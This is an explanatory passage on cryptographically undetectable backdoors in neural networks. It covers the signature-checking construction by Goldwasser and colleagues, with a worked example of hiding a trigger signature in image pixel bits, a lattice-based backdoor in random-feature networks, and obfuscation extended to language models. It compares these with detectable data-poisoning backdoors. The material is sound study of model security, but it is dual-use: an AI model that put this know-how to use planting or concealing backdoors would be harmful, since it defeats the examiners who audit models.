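To activate the backdoor, the attacker leaves w unchanged, sets y to 0 to get the output +1 or to 1 to get −1, signs w and y together, and writes the signature into σ. An ordinary input has practically no chance of containing a valid signature, so the backdoor doesn't reduce accuracy on clean inputs.

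For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, y and a 2,048-bit signature could in principle be stored in the last binary digit of 2,049 of the 150,528 pixel values. About half of those digits would already be right. Correcting the others would change each of their pixel values by one step, giving a PSNR of about 70 decibels, and nobody could see the difference. The signature would be valid only for this picture, and in this basic form, recompressing the file would almost certainly invalidate it.

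Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, without the secret key, no efficient test that only submits inputs and reads the answers can tell the backdoored classifier from the original with more than a negligible advantage over guessing. A test is efficient if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the signature's length, and an advantage is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do, but much of modern cryptography depends on them.

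What an examiner can discover depends on what the examiner has:

| Available to the examiner | What the examiner can discover |
|---|---|
| Answers to inputs of the examiner's choice, without the secret key | Nothing that distinguishes the backdoored classifier from the original, except with negligible probability |
| The complete network, including its weights | Possibly the signature check, and so the backdoor's existence, but no input that activates it |
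| The complete network and examples of triggered inputs | That the backdoor exists, but not how to trigger it on a new input |

The theorem does not guarantee that the signature check is hidden from someone who reads the network. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (2025) explicitly keeps the check separate, in its own circuit beside an unmodified classifier. The theorem also does not guarantee that triggered images will pass a statistical test of their pixels.

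A separate construction by Goldwasser and colleagues is undetectable even to someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The attacker replaces these with numbers that look random but contain a secret direction. Distinguishing the replacements from truly random numbers would require solving certain lattice problems (lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions), which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The trigger is the same secret change for every input, so anyone who sees both an original and its triggered copy can find the change and reuse it. The proof does not cover ordinary deep networks, in which training changes every layer.

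*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) combines signatures with obfuscation, which makes a program's workings unreadable without changing its behaviour. The paper proves that an examiner can't find the backdoor even with the complete network, provided the network has been obfuscated this way and further cryptographic assumptions hold.

Theorems by Goldwasser and colleagues show that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors exist that no efficient test of a given kind can detect. This is narrower than their statement that detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible under those assumptions. Ordinary learned triggers lack this protection, however faint they are. A backdoor that checks a cryptographic signature rejects a nearly correct signature just as it rejects any other wrong one, so its response can't guide a search.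 A classifier with a learned trigger usually responds more strongly as a pattern approaches the trigger, and an optimiser can follow that response. A fixed trigger also has no secret key, so anyone who obtains it can use it on other images.

Training on poisoned images also changes the weights and features throughout the network, and an efficient test may be able to distinguish the result from an ordinary network. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that backdoors planted by data poisoning will not meet their definition of undetectability, because existing methods can find statistical traces of poisoned images in a network's features.
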